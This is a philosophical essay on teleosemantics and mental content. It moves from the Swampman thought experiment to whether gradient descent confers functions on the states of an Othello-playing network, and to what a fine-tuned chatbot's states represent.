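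This answers the objection, but it also weakens the theory. Papineau thinks it is only a question of English usage whether "belief" refers to the role, to whatever fills the role in the situation we are discussing, or always to the kind of state that fills it in the actual world. Swampman lacks beliefs only on the third reading. On the other two he has them, and history makes no difference to whether a duplicate of Davidson can think. The central claim of teleosemantics could therefore be true even if historical externalism, as a claim about all possible duplicates, is false.

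By 2022 Papineau was defending a stronger claim. He argued that ordinary people may recognise representation by its surface signs, as they recognise water, but investigation has shown that its underlying nature includes a history of selection. Swampman would then be a fake representer, as XYZ is fake water. Peter Schulte had objected in 2020 that the two cases differ. A description can fit water, as "the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the earth" does, without telling us what water is. "H₂O" does tell us, because the chemical structure explains why water is colourless, drinkable and so on. The present structure of the brain, rather than a history of selection, explains in this way why a belief now has the causes and effects it has, and Swampman has the same structure.

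Schulte suggested that history might instead explain why true judgements meet a standard and false ones fall short of it. Papineau rejects this suggestion. If the standard is one we ought to meet, evolution can't supply it, just as the possibility that our knuckles evolved for hitting people gives us no reason to hit anyone. If the standard only sorts judgements into correct and incorrect, theories that don't appeal to history can do that too. Papineau's answer to Schulte is that a kind can be unified by a shared history rather than a shared inner structure. Millikan's species are kinds of this sort, so the idea is respectable. But Papineau also concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today, and someone who wanted a theory of content for that purpose could reasonably leave history out.

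Millikan (2010), in *On Knowing the Meaning; With a Coda on Swampman*, gives a more general reason to distrust verdicts about Swampman. She argues that no shared rule for applying basic empirical words fixes their meaning, so we can't discover what such a word covers by asking when we would apply it. If "thought" is one of these words, our readiness to apply it to Swampman is weak evidence that he has thoughts.

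Daniel Dennett has less patience with the thought experiment. He compares it to asking whether a cow that gave birth to an atom-for-atom duplicate of a shark would have given birth to a shark. A biologist would think the question was a joke, because anything physically like a shark has shark parents, and biology doesn't need a rule for the imagined exception. Millikan is similarly dismissive at the end of *On Swampkinds*. Biologists tell her that large molecules such as haemoglobin don't form when the right parts collide, because cells build them through long chains of reactions in the right order. She adds that physics may allow Davidson's decay to happen in reverse, but a man who formed that way would himself run in reverse, and his freshest memories would be of what he was about to do.

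Dennett is right that nothing in zoology depends on the cow's calf. The question about content is different, because the theories disagree about whether history or present physical makeup matters, and the two nearly always occur together. A case that separates them, however silly, shows what each theory is committed to. Such cases can also be real, which weakens Dennett's complaint. Papineau accepts that many actual swamp people would refute teleosemantics, and people can make networks whose weights come from chance instead of training.

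### The first creature with a new state

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, thinks the actual world has always contained creatures sufficiently like Swampman. Representation must have begun somewhere. Suppose a mutation gives an animal, C1, a state, R, that no animal has had before. R occurs when a certain kind of thing, X, is nearby, and it makes C1 respond in a way that helps C1 survive. C1 lives long and leaves many offspring, who inherit R and respond to X exactly as C1 did.

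R has a very short history of selection in the offspring, so on the teleosemantic account it can have content there. In C1, R does the same work but has no content on this account, because it has no such history. Peters concludes that teleosemanticists must deny content to a real animal while granting it to others that behave in just the same way. He does not think they can dismiss C1 as a rare exception, because every type of representation must have had a first owner. He also argues that gradual evolution doesn't remove the problem, because it still includes a step, however small, from no content to content.

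The example is real enough to avoid Papineau's reply, but it loses much of what made Swampman persuasive. C1 isn't a duplicate of her offspring, she has ancestors, and most of her parts have functions. Teleosemantics denies her only one content, for one new state, which is far easier to believe than that a man who seems to be complaining about the mud has no thoughts. Peters replies that these differences are irrelevant, since only R is in question and R has the same effects in mother and offspring. But that is a reason to give R the same content in both only if present effects fix content, which historical externalists deny.

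In 1989 Graham Macdonald raised a related worry that if R represents nothing in C1, selection can't have favoured R for representing, and it is unclear how representation got started. One possible answer is that selection favoured R because it made animals respond to X at the right moments, and that R's content is a result of this success rather than its cause. Similarly, the first hearts that pumped blood did not yet have the function of pumping it, but selection favoured them because they pumped it.

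Peters extends his argument to philosophers such as Dretske and Michael Tye, who think conscious experience is a certain kind of content. If they also accept teleosemantics, they must say that the first creature with the state that makes its descendants conscious was not conscious itself, though it behaved exactly as they did. Consciousness then seems to make no difference to behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that pain makes people pull their hands off hot plates. This problem arises only for those who hold both theories.

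### Content within a few seconds

The conflict would be milder if Swampman could acquire thoughts quickly. Davidson's footnote already allows him to acquire a history, and Lalor argues that he can do so within a single act. Suppose Lalor is about to wave away a fly when his swamp double appears, and both begin to move a hand. If there is no fly near the double, he soon stops, as Lalor would, but if there is one, he keeps waving and follows it with his eyes because seeing it sustains the movement. Lalor holds that by then the states controlling the waving are about the fly. They persist because of their recent connection with it, which gives them the kind of history that confers functions, though it is only a moment long.

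Swampman acquires the rest gradually. When he faces a tree and its outline comes into focus, his brain keeps using the cells that tracked the outline, and those cells now represent edges. If he seems to want to climb a beech but has never encountered one, he can ask a passer-by where the nearest beech is and acquire the reference from the answer. He will never remember climbing beeches in the 1970s, because he didn't exist then. Lalor responds to the objection that nobody learns so quickly by saying that someone who rides off on their first try has still ridden a bicycle.

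Shea's theory allows something similar, because its task functions need not come from evolution. If eating keeps Swampman alive and success strengthens the habits that led to it, he will have functions, and with them a basis for content, soon after he leaves the swamp and long before he has descendants.

Neander doesn't accept that Swampman can learn. As Lalor reports her view, learning needs states that already represent simple things such as edges, and these get their content from evolution. Swampman can therefore only "replica-learn" and form replica beliefs. Lalor's edge example answers this directly, and answers it well if feedback can confer a function without evolution. But we still need to explain what makes something count as success. In Davidson, food and the relief of pain strengthened some habits and not others because of evolution, whereas in Swampman they do so by accident.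 Shea can reply that learning requires only that certain results actually strengthen a habit, as electric current does in the rat that presses a lever for it.

Even so, Swampman has no thoughts in his first moments, which contradicts premise 4 as stated, since it concerns the moment he appears. How much this matters depends on whether the intuition behind the premise is about that moment. If people find it incredible that Swampman could write philosophy for years and never mean anything, a theory on which he has thoughts after a few seconds removes most of the difficulty. It will not satisfy someone convinced that he feels puzzled the instant he appears.

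### Theories that need no past

On a functional role theory, a state's content comes from what causes it, how it combines with other states and what behaviour it leads to. Swampman's states play the same roles as Davidson's, so from the moment he appears he believes most of what Davidson believed. On success semantics, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, a belief is true in the circumstances in which the actions it prompts would satisfy the believer's desires. A desire is satisfied by whatever typically results from it and makes it go away. A third theory of this sort is Nanay's account of functions, which bases them on what would help a creature now, not on what helped its ancestors. On this account, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping, and the double who clutches his chest is as ill as the man he copies. Papineau concedes that success semantics and theories like Nanay's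 appear to explain as much about present behaviour as his own theory does, and that they also cover creatures without a past.

They still have to meet Millikan's challenge to say which circumstances count. Tye proposed in 1998 that for a creature without a design, normal conditions are those in which it has settled, provided it does well in them. Peters objects with the example of an animal that wastes energy fleeing from a harmless, slithery creature. The state that makes it flee does it no good, so on Tye's proposal that state isn't about the slithery creatures. If they then catch a disease that would kill the animal, fleeing becomes useful and the state comes to be about them, though nothing inside the animal has changed. Peters finds this unacceptable for consciousness, which could then start or stop because of a change in other animals' health. It is less strange for content, since externalists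 already accept that content can depend on surroundings. But the proposal leaves Swampman's first moments unclear, because he hasn't yet settled anywhere or done well or badly.

Dennett's interpretationist theory also does without the past. On this theory, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent that has them. We can predict Swampman's behavior this way as easily as Davidson's, and knowing about the lightning would not improve the predictions. Davidson also thought that an interpreter must be able to discover a thought, but he denied that Swampman has any. His interpreter finds out what people mean by noticing what causes them to say it. She would have to watch Swampman deal with things for a while to interpret him, and by the time she had enough evidence, he would have a past.

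Abram Demski, who writes about AI safety, has tried to state the choice between past and present in more general terms. He starts from the idea that a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect, as people make and correct a map to fit the land. This optimisation can be historical or structural. A thing is historically optimised if some process in its past, such as evolution or a person, made it fit. It is structurally optimised if assuming that it serves a purpose is a good way to predict what it is like, whatever its origin. Swampman isn't historically optimised when he appears, but he is structurally optimised, because someone who guessed that his eyes were good for seeing and his memories good for finding his way home would repeatedly be right.

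A drawback of the structural reading is that it gives meaning to accidental patterns. The universe contains an enormous amount of gas, and its atoms keep moving into new arrangements. Somewhere, at some time, they will happen to spell "1+1=2". On the historical reading this means nothing, because nothing arranged the atoms so that they would state a truth. Demski thinks the structural reading can't exclude the case by objecting that expecting messages is generally a poor way to predict gas. It works perfectly for this patch at this moment, and we have to be able to judge things one at a time, or Swampman will not count either. Demski thinks one may choose to accept this drawback, and leaves the choice open.

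James Diacoumis, in a comment on Demski's argument, tries to grant content to Swampman without granting it to the pattern in the gas. He uses the producers and consumers of signals from Millikan's account of the frog, but drops the requirement of a history. No mechanism in the gas makes the pattern as a signal, and none uses it as one. If a passing mathematician reads it, the content comes from her. Swampman has a complete system of producers and consumers, organised just like ours, and for Diacoumis that is enough for content. In his view, systems usually come to have content through optimisation, but they have it because of how their parts now work together.

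This separates Swampman from the gas without relying on how improbable either is. It also suggests that we can infer little about Swampman from the gas. "1+1=2" is notation, which has derived content even in a textbook, and we can deny that marks have original content without denying that a creature able to read them does. A functional role theorist can therefore agree that the gas means nothing, because the pattern plays no role in anything, and still hold that Swampman thinks. The gas example counts against theories that look only for a fit between a pattern and the world.

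Diacoumis acknowledges a difficulty in his own proposal, which is that without a history it may not be clear which consumer a state is for. Millikan can say that selection shaped the frog's eye to serve its tongue. But suppose one part of Swampman's brain sends signals to ten others, and each one's response would succeed only if something different were true. The present wiring may then leave ten candidates for what the signals are about.

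## A network trained on a board game, and whether gradient descent is selection

Unlike Swampman, who has no history, a trained network has a long one, and its engineers can often say what happened at each step. It is less clear whether this is the right kind of history to give the network's states functions and, through those functions, content. A network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello is a good test case because researchers know what its states should track and have checked whether they do.

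### What the Othello networks learned

Othello players take turns to place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting from four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc never leaves its square, but its colour may change many times. Working out who holds each square from a list of moves therefore requires applying the rules move by move.

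Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network only on such lists. It was a smaller version of the kind of network used in chatbots, with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square that a player can fill. Nobody gave it the rules, or told it that there was a board or that C4 is next to B4. Gradient descent started from random weights and adjusted them over 20 million games of random legal moves. Afterwards the network's top prediction in unfamiliar games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

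The team used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small, separate classifier that receives only the network's activations and predicts whether a given square is empty, black or white. Their best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, while probes of the same kind on an untrained network were wrong about 26 per cent of the time. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, so the team concluded that the network stored the board in some complicated form.

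*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents the board in a simple form. A linear probe could classify each square as holding a disc of the player about to move, a disc of the opponent or nothing, with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy. The network codes discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than as black and white.

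A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both teams also intervened. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network relies on those activations, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. They counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed, and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer.

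More recently, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, investigated whether the network represents the rules as well as the board. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and the three kinds from one another. The total probability that the network gave to illegal moves rose during a game but reached only about 7 per cent near the end.

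Cao and colleagues also repeat a warning from Keyon Vafa and colleagues about a network trained on human championship games. The network would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same position. When a small fraction of its moves were replaced with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. It had far fewer games to learn from than the network trained on random games, and even the best probes that Li's team tried on their championship network misclassified about 9 per cent of squares. The evidence that activations track the board is therefore much stronger for the random-game network, and the rest of the argument is about that one.

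### Two requirements on selection

If the activations have the function of tracking the board, they must have acquired it through training. Whether training can confer functions depends on how similar a process must be to natural selection to do so.

Justin Garson's generalised selected effects theory (2017) gives a strict answer. On this theory, a trait's function is an activity that contributed to the trait's differential reproduction or retention within a population, meaning that some members reproduced or lasted better than others. Garson includes retention because some things compete without leaving copies. Early in life, for instance, several nerve endings may compete for one muscle fibre until only one remains, and whatever that one did to win can be its function even though it has no offspring. He requires a population in order to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast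 soft ones, but nobody thinks that the function of a rock's hardness is to resist waves. Garson can say that the rocks don't form a population in the relevant sense, because one rock's survival doesn't affect its neighbours' prospects.

The looser answer is that feedback has to stabilise what works, whether or not there were rivals. Shea's condition for functions from learning is of this sort, and so, apparently, is the one in Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Their condition is that a state was selected "through evolution, learning, or training" because the information it carried helped the system to persist or reproduce. They tentatively suggest that training on prediction alone may sometimes meet this condition, and their example is a network that predicts legal moves in a board game.

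### One update

Following one update helps show which requirement gradient descent meets. The game and the rules in this example are real, but the numbers are invented.

Black opens at F4, which traps the white disc on E4. White can now reply at D3, F3 or F5. Suppose White plays F5 in this training game, trapping the black disc on E5, and the network had given F5 a probability of 0.2, so the loss is about 1.6. Suppose also that an activation in a late layer, *a*, tends to be high when the opponent of the player to move has a disc on E5. Here *a* is 0.5. The network multiplies it by a weight, *w*, of 0.3 and adds the result to the score from which it computes the probability of F5.

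With this kind of loss, the derivative with respect to a square's score is the probability that the network gave the square, minus 1 if the square came next and minus 0 if it didn't. For F5 that is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The gradient for *w* is this number times *a*:

∂*L*/∂*w* = −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4

With a learning rate of 0.1, the update rule raises *w* from 0.3 to 0.34. If *a* had been zero, *w* would not have changed.

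The calculation then goes back a layer. If *a* affects only the score for F5, the derivative of the loss with respect to *a* is −0.8 × 0.3 = −0.24, so a higher *a* would have reduced the loss. An earlier weight, *u*, that feeds into *a* from a unit with the value 1 therefore goes up by 0.024. This happens only because *w* was already passing *a* on to the score for F5. In Millikan's terms, *u* belongs to the producer of the signal and *w* to its consumer, and each update adjusts them to each other.

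The next game may open the same way and continue with D3. The derivative for F5's score is then +0.2, and *w* and *u* go down a little. If the three legal replies are equally common, the average derivative is 0.2 − ⅓, or about −0.13, so F5's score rises on average until its probability reaches one third. An illegal reply such as C5 never comes next, so every game pushes its score down. No single game favours tracking the board, but over millions of games the weights settle where legal moves get probabilities in line with how often they are played and illegal moves get almost none. An activation that indicates who holds E5 helps produce this result.

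### For and against calling this selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that such a history is close enough to evolution for teleosemantics. Traits that improve fitness tend to persist, and so do configurations of weights that reduce error. They concede that mutations are random while training changes weights in the direction of lower loss. They think this difference doesn't matter, because in both cases an optimisation process makes clear what it means to have a goal and to pursue it normally or abnormally.

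It probably doesn't matter that the changes to the weights weren't random, since breeders who could choose their animals' mutations would still be selecting if they kept the animals that did best. A strict theorist will object that there was no competition. There was only one network, and nobody discarded a rival with a lower *w* for predicting games less well. The procedure calculated from a derivative that raising *w* would reduce the loss, and raised it. When the weight reached 0.34, no network with that value had yet succeeded at anything. Natural selection can't work this way, because it can favour only traits that have already had effects.

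This describes a single step fairly but is misleading about the whole run. Once *w* is 0.34, it affects real predictions, and the next derivative depends on those effects. If the weight has gone too far, training on later games moves it back. A full explanation of why *w* ends up near its final value has to mention how *w* affected thousands of predictions, both at that value and at the ones just before it. That satisfies the looser requirement but not Garson's, because the successive versions of the network never exist side by side, and none of them persists by outcompeting another.

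There may still be rivals inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein describe another experiment, in which Nanda and a different team trained a network on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. The network at first memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method, and after that the memorised material disappeared. Two mechanisms did the same job in one network, and the more general one lasted. This is much more like the nerve endings on the muscle fibre than like the rocks. But this was one network on one task, and nobody has shown that board tracking in Othello replaced a rival mechanism in this way.

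The argument from optimisation also needs more than the fact that some quantity goes down, because that alone can't confer functions. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, point out that the equation for gradient descent is the one physicists use for a particle drifting downhill through a thick fluid. A bead that sinks through syrup into a dent is "minimising" its energy, but its position has no function. The network differs from the bead because its weights affect the loss through what the network does with a game, and because each weight moves according to its own contribution to the result. A defender of the looser requirement should rest the case on these differences, not on the presence of a goal.

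Another objection is that people set the network's goal. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak observes that engineers also tune the inner states of an ordinary controller, such as one that regulates room temperature, for successful behaviour. In both cases a person judges what counts as success, and he doubts that a network's complexity changes anything. If he is right, the functions that training confers derive from the trainers' purposes and can't explain original content. But Li's team wanted accurate predictions of moves. They didn't ask for activations that track the board, and discovered them only through experiments. The team's purposes explain why there was feedback, just as an experimenter's purposes explain why a rat gets a current to its brain when it presses a lever. The looser requirement concerns only what the feedback stabilised, which is a separate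 question.

### The board or the next move

Even if the activations have a function, that doesn't settle their content, because the same problem arises as with the frog. The activations responded to lists of moves, matched the arrangement of discs, and helped predict the next move, and they could be about any of these.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises a series of studies as showing that the network first updates its record of the board and then uses the record to find legal moves. On Millikan's theory, the record's content is whatever had to be so for its consumer, the process that finds legal moves, to succeed in the way it historically did. An activation for E5 helped to predict F5 when the opponent really held E5, so the record is most naturally taken to be about the board. This conclusion is harder to reach on a theory like Neander's, where content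 depends on the causes that a system responds to, because the network received only moves. A defender of such a theory could appeal to the program that generated the games, which had to keep some record of the board to find legal moves, but this record influenced the network only through the moves.

The moves alone don't determine the board either. In the experiments in *MetaOthello* (2026), the same sequence of moves produces different boards under different update rules. If the activations are about a board on which trapped discs change colour, that is because the training games followed that rule.

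The board reading can also explain the results of the interventions. Li's team changed the activations for one square so that they indicated the wrong colour. Where the real and altered boards allowed different moves, the network's predictions nearly always matched the altered board. We would expect this if the state now misrepresented the square and the rest of the network still used it in the usual way. An ahistorical theory can explain the same result from the network's present wiring, so the interventions are stronger evidence that the state has content than that its content comes from the network's history.

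### Training by mutation

If the trouble with gradient descent is that it tries no variants, one can train a network by a method that does. Neuroevolution is the general name for methods that change weights at random and keep changes according to how well the network then performs. Whitelam and colleagues studied the simplest version:

1. Start with a network and calculate its loss.
2. Add a small random number to every weight. The numbers average zero and have variance σ².
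3. If the loss has not gone up, keep the new network. If it has gone up by Δ*L*, keep the new network with probability *e*^(−βΔ*L*) and otherwise go back to the old one. The constant β sets how harshly the procedure treats bad mutations.
4. Repeat.

They proved that as the mutations become very small, this procedure amounts to gradient descent with random noise. The reasoning is easy to follow for a single weight with a positive gradient *g*. A small mutation ε changes the loss by about *g*ε. Half of the mutations lower the weight, which reduces the loss, so the procedure keeps them all. The other half raise it, and the procedure keeps each of these with a probability of about 1 − β*g*ε. Without rejections, the moves up and down would cancel out on average. The rejections remove some upward movement, which leaves

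average change in the weight = −(βσ²/2) × *g*

This is the rule for gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. (If the procedure never accepts a worse network, the rule becomes a variant of gradient descent in which the size of the step does not depend on the size of the gradient.) The team checked the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 7,489 adjustable numbers, averaging 100 mutating runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent.

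This counts against the view that using the derivative makes the difference to content. The two procedures take the weights along the same path on average and respond to the same facts about the loss. It would be odd if activations that track the board had content in a network trained by trying variants but none in a network trained by calculating the derivative.

A strict theorist can point out, though, that the equivalence holds only on average and is exact only for vanishingly small mutations, and that single runs can stray far from the gradient-descent path. More importantly, functions depend on what actually happened, and two processes can reach the same result through different kinds of cause. A forged banknote differs from a real one in how it was made, even if the two match perfectly. The proof may also not satisfy strict theorists, because it needs only one network at a time, and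 Whitelam and colleagues stress that no population is required. A mutant does compete with its parent for a single place, but Garson's theory would need a criterion for whether two networks make a population.

### Selection by random guessing

One method clearly does involve rival variants. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) took language models that had already learned to predict text and made thousands of copies of each, with a different small random change to all the weights of every copy. They scored each copy on a set of practice problems, kept the best 50 or so, and let these vote on the answers to new problems. The procedure calculates no derivatives. The variants exist side by side, and the researchers keep some of them because they did better than the others.

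The method worked about as well as standard ways of training a model further with the same amount of computing, and sometimes better, although the voting accounts for much of this and helps the standard methods too. On networks that had no earlier training, its scores stayed near zero. Random guessing succeeds only because gradient descent has already brought the weights to a region where, in large models, many small changes happen to help. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports repeating the search on 18 models. On a set of school mathematics problems, an average of one in five of the candidates scored a second time counted as real improvements.

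On Garson's theory, this final, small adjustment is a good candidate for conferring functions, while the enormous amount of training before it may have conferred none. This is uncomfortable because almost everything that lets the chosen copies solve a mathematics problem was there before selection, which made only the final difference. Gan and Isola also used gradient descent to train a single model on the answers of the 50 winners. Starting from a model that solved 58.8 per cent of the school problems, the vote reached 76.4 per cent and the single model 74.9 per cent. The strict requirement separates these two outcomes, but their performance does not reflect the distinction.

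A historical externalist can't object to that much, having already accepted that perfect duplicates may differ in content. The better reason to doubt the line comes from why history was supposed to matter. A part's function was meant to explain why the part is there by citing what it did. Selection among whole networks provides this explanation rather crudely, because it keeps or discards each copy whole, with helpful and useless changes together. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for every weight from that weight's own effect on the error. If what matters is that a part's past effects explain its presence, gradient descent meets the condition at least as well as random guessing followed by selection.

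That doesn't refute Garson, whose population requirement serves a separate purpose, excluding the rocks. A looser theory has to exclude them some other way. Shea, for example, requires that feedback from an outcome make a system more disposed to produce it. Given a restriction like that, the difference between calculating an improvement and finding one by chance seems to be a difference in training speed, and a poor reason to attribute content to one network's states but not to another's.

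### By-products

Some parts of a trained network are not there because they helped. Suppose that a unit's value is zero in every training game. The gradient for any outgoing weight is then the error multiplied by zero, so ordinary gradient descent never changes that weight. The weight keeps its random initial value, and since none of its effects explain this value, it has no etiological function. Under mutation, it follows from the equations of Whitelam and colleagues that the same weight would drift because its gradient is zero, typically to a distance of about 100σ after 10,000 small mutations. Its effects would not explain the new value either, so the weight would still have no etiological function.

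The idle weight differs from a weight whose gradients average out to zero because it has reached a good value. Individual games still push that second weight up and down, and training would bring it back if something moved it away, whereas training would not correct the idle weight.

Whole patterns of activation can be by-products too. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note that a state may carry information relevant to a system's goals, in an easily usable form, and still play no part in what the system does. The probes on untrained Othello networks are a similar case. They identified about three squares in four correctly because even random weights preserve some information about the moves, although training had not put that information there.

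Cao and colleagues report a more interesting candidate. They measured how far the activations shift from one move to the next, and compared the shifts just before a given move with those just after it. On this measure alone, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. So an observer can sometimes detect an illegal move from the activations. But the network was trained only on legal games, so no reaction to an illegal move can have reduced its loss in training. On a history-based theory, the reaction therefore does not have the function of indicating illegal moves, even if a referee could use it that way. It is probably a side effect of machinery that training shaped for legal play, as the heart's thump is a side effect of pumping.

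The network does not always use its record of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the network first had all 64 squares right with the layer where it first had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the moves right at an earlier layer than the squares, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that when few squares are empty, the network can find legal moves by some shortcut. But when they altered the board record late in the game, the predictions still changed to match. A part can keep its function even if something else sometimes performs it, provided that the part performed it often enough before to explain why it is there. The Othello board record did so in the first half of each game.

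## What the states of a chatbot are about, given how it was trained

The Othello network learned from lists of moves that a program generated by following the rules of one game. A chatbot learns from text that people have written about all kinds of subjects, and then from people's opinions of its answers. Even if this training gives functions to states inside the network, as the looser requirement on selection allows, we still need to know which functions. Training may have kept a state that helps with questions about Paris because the state matched Paris, because it matched what people write about Paris, or because it led to answers that people liked. Each of these would give the state a different content.

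### The Vector Grounding Problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more entries, never to a horse or a cup of tea. Harnad was worried about computer programs that manipulate symbols. In a paper that appeared in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same worry about language models, which calculate with long lists of numbers, or vectors. The Vector Grounding Problem, as they call it, is how these vectors could have original content about the world, meaning that they are about things outside language independently of how people interpret them.

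Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known reason for doubt in 2020. They imagined two castaways on neighbouring islands who exchange messages by telegraph, and a very clever octopus that taps the cable. The octopus knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways. Its replies may be sensible, but it has no way of connecting the signal "coconut" with coconuts, so it seems to mean nothing by the word. A model trained only on text appears to be in the same position.

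Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is not, or not always. They draw on teleosemantic theories for two conditions under which a state is about something in the world:

1. The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying this information helped the system.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People who have seen fires write about fires, so text carries traces of fires, and training passes some of those traces on to the network. This link is indirect, but so is the link between most of us and enriched uranium. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that the network's links are much like many of our own. But a text-only model differs from us in having only indirect links, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge. Williams (2025), in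 *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds the difficulty that people constantly write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence of a coconut nearby.

The second condition has to rule out most candidates for what a chatbot's states are about, because text carries information about so many things. These include keyboards, since people tend to hit adjacent keys by mistake, but nobody would conclude that a chatbot's states are mostly about keyboards.

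### Selection for true answers

The clearest case for the second condition comes from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Engineers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

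In a 2025 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière simplify this to a case in which the judges prefer whichever answer is more truthful. A state that carries information about Paris makes true answers about Paris more likely, so fine-tuning strengthens it. Whether the answers succeed depends on Paris itself as well as on how people write. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a state has the function of carrying information about Paris. The network's immediate function is still to predict the next fragment of text, but it now has a further function that it performs by doing so, much as a heart helps supply oxygen by pumping blood. A chatbot that often makes things up could still have states with this function, just as a vervet's alarm can be about eagles even if most alarms are false.

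Williams reaches a similar conclusion from Shea's account of task functions. In Williams's example, Poland's capital moves from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has hardly spread and most people still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict text, but fails if its task is to name the capital. Williams assigns the first task to a model that has only had pre-training, because pre-training does nothing to discourage the most likely continuation when it is false. Fine-tuning with human feedback tends to discourage false answers because they are false, so an answer that is a success for a pre-trained model can be a failure for a fine-tuned one.

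Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is fairly marginal. Pre-training gives language models most of their abilities, so it would be odd if fine-tuning were what made their states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states have content. This seems right, since on their view the frog's state has content even though the frog can do very little. But the reply doesn't explain how a small adjustment gives functions to states that already existed and were doing something else.

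### What prediction alone might select

The more tentative argument, that pre-training can sometimes be enough, is based on efficiency. There are countless ways of writing that Paris is the capital of France. A network could memorise each wording, or it could store the fact once and use it to predict all of them. Storing the fact takes far fewer weights, so training favours states that track whatever lies behind the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim this only for limited domains such as Othello, where the rules determine which moves are legal, whereas the facts about Paris only partly determine what someone will write next.

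They also suggest that a prompt can give a network a temporary task. Given a few examples of a pattern, a language model can often continue it without any change to its weights, and the pattern may depend on the world. Calling this selection is harder to justify, because the network gets no feedback on its answer while producing it. When Lalor's newly formed Swampman waved at a fly, by contrast, seeing the fly kept the movement going.

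Experiments on ordinary language models have found what looks like stored knowledge of the world. Williams describes work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that the names of similar colours produced similar activations in models trained only on text. This is a structural correspondence, meaning that relations among states inside the network match relations among things outside it. But such correspondences are easy to find and can arise by chance. For example, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The colour result also has a rival explanation. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the network might rely on a correspondence with patterns of word use and match the colours only as a side effect.

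On Williams's account, a correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it to perform a task. Later processing must respond to the internal relation, and success at the task must depend on how well that relation matches the particular thing outside the system. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provide some evidence that later processing does respond to such relations. They took a vector that a language model added to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and added it while the model was processing other countries. This often raised the ranking of the right capital, turning "China" into "Beijing", for example, but it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

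Evidence of the second is harder to get. Chen and colleagues took activations for the names of cities and pushed them away from the values that matched the cities' real locations, and the models became worse at naming each city's country. Williams points out that these models had only been trained to predict text, so the researchers should have scored the answers by probability rather than truth. The researchers also didn't compare the real map with patterns of word use. A better test would use cases where the two differ. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so one could shift a network's states towards the real capitals or towards the commonly paired cities, and see which improves its predictions more. If the real capitals did, that would be evidence that the network uses the facts to predict text.

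### The Great Wall and the raters

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to argue against the idea that chatbots have states about the world. It argues that the states of a pre-trained network represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards what people believe, as expressed in text and in their ratings of answers.

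An invented case shows how much depends on this. Suppose that all the people who rate a chatbot's answers believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. It isn't. When the question comes up in fine-tuning, the chatbot sometimes answers "yes" and sometimes "no", and the raters always prefer "yes". Afterwards the question reliably produces a state, G, and G leads the later layers to answer "yes". G could have any of three contents:

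- that "yes" is the usual answer to this question in text;
- that the raters believe the Wall is visible from the Moon; or
- that the Wall is visible from the Moon.

Whether G is accurate depends on which content it has, and on what people write and believe:

| Content of G | Most text repeats the myth, and the raters believe it | Most text corrects the myth, but the raters believe it | Most text repeats the myth, but the raters know better |
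|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | accurate | error | accurate |
| The raters' belief | accurate | accurate | error |
| The world | error | error | error |

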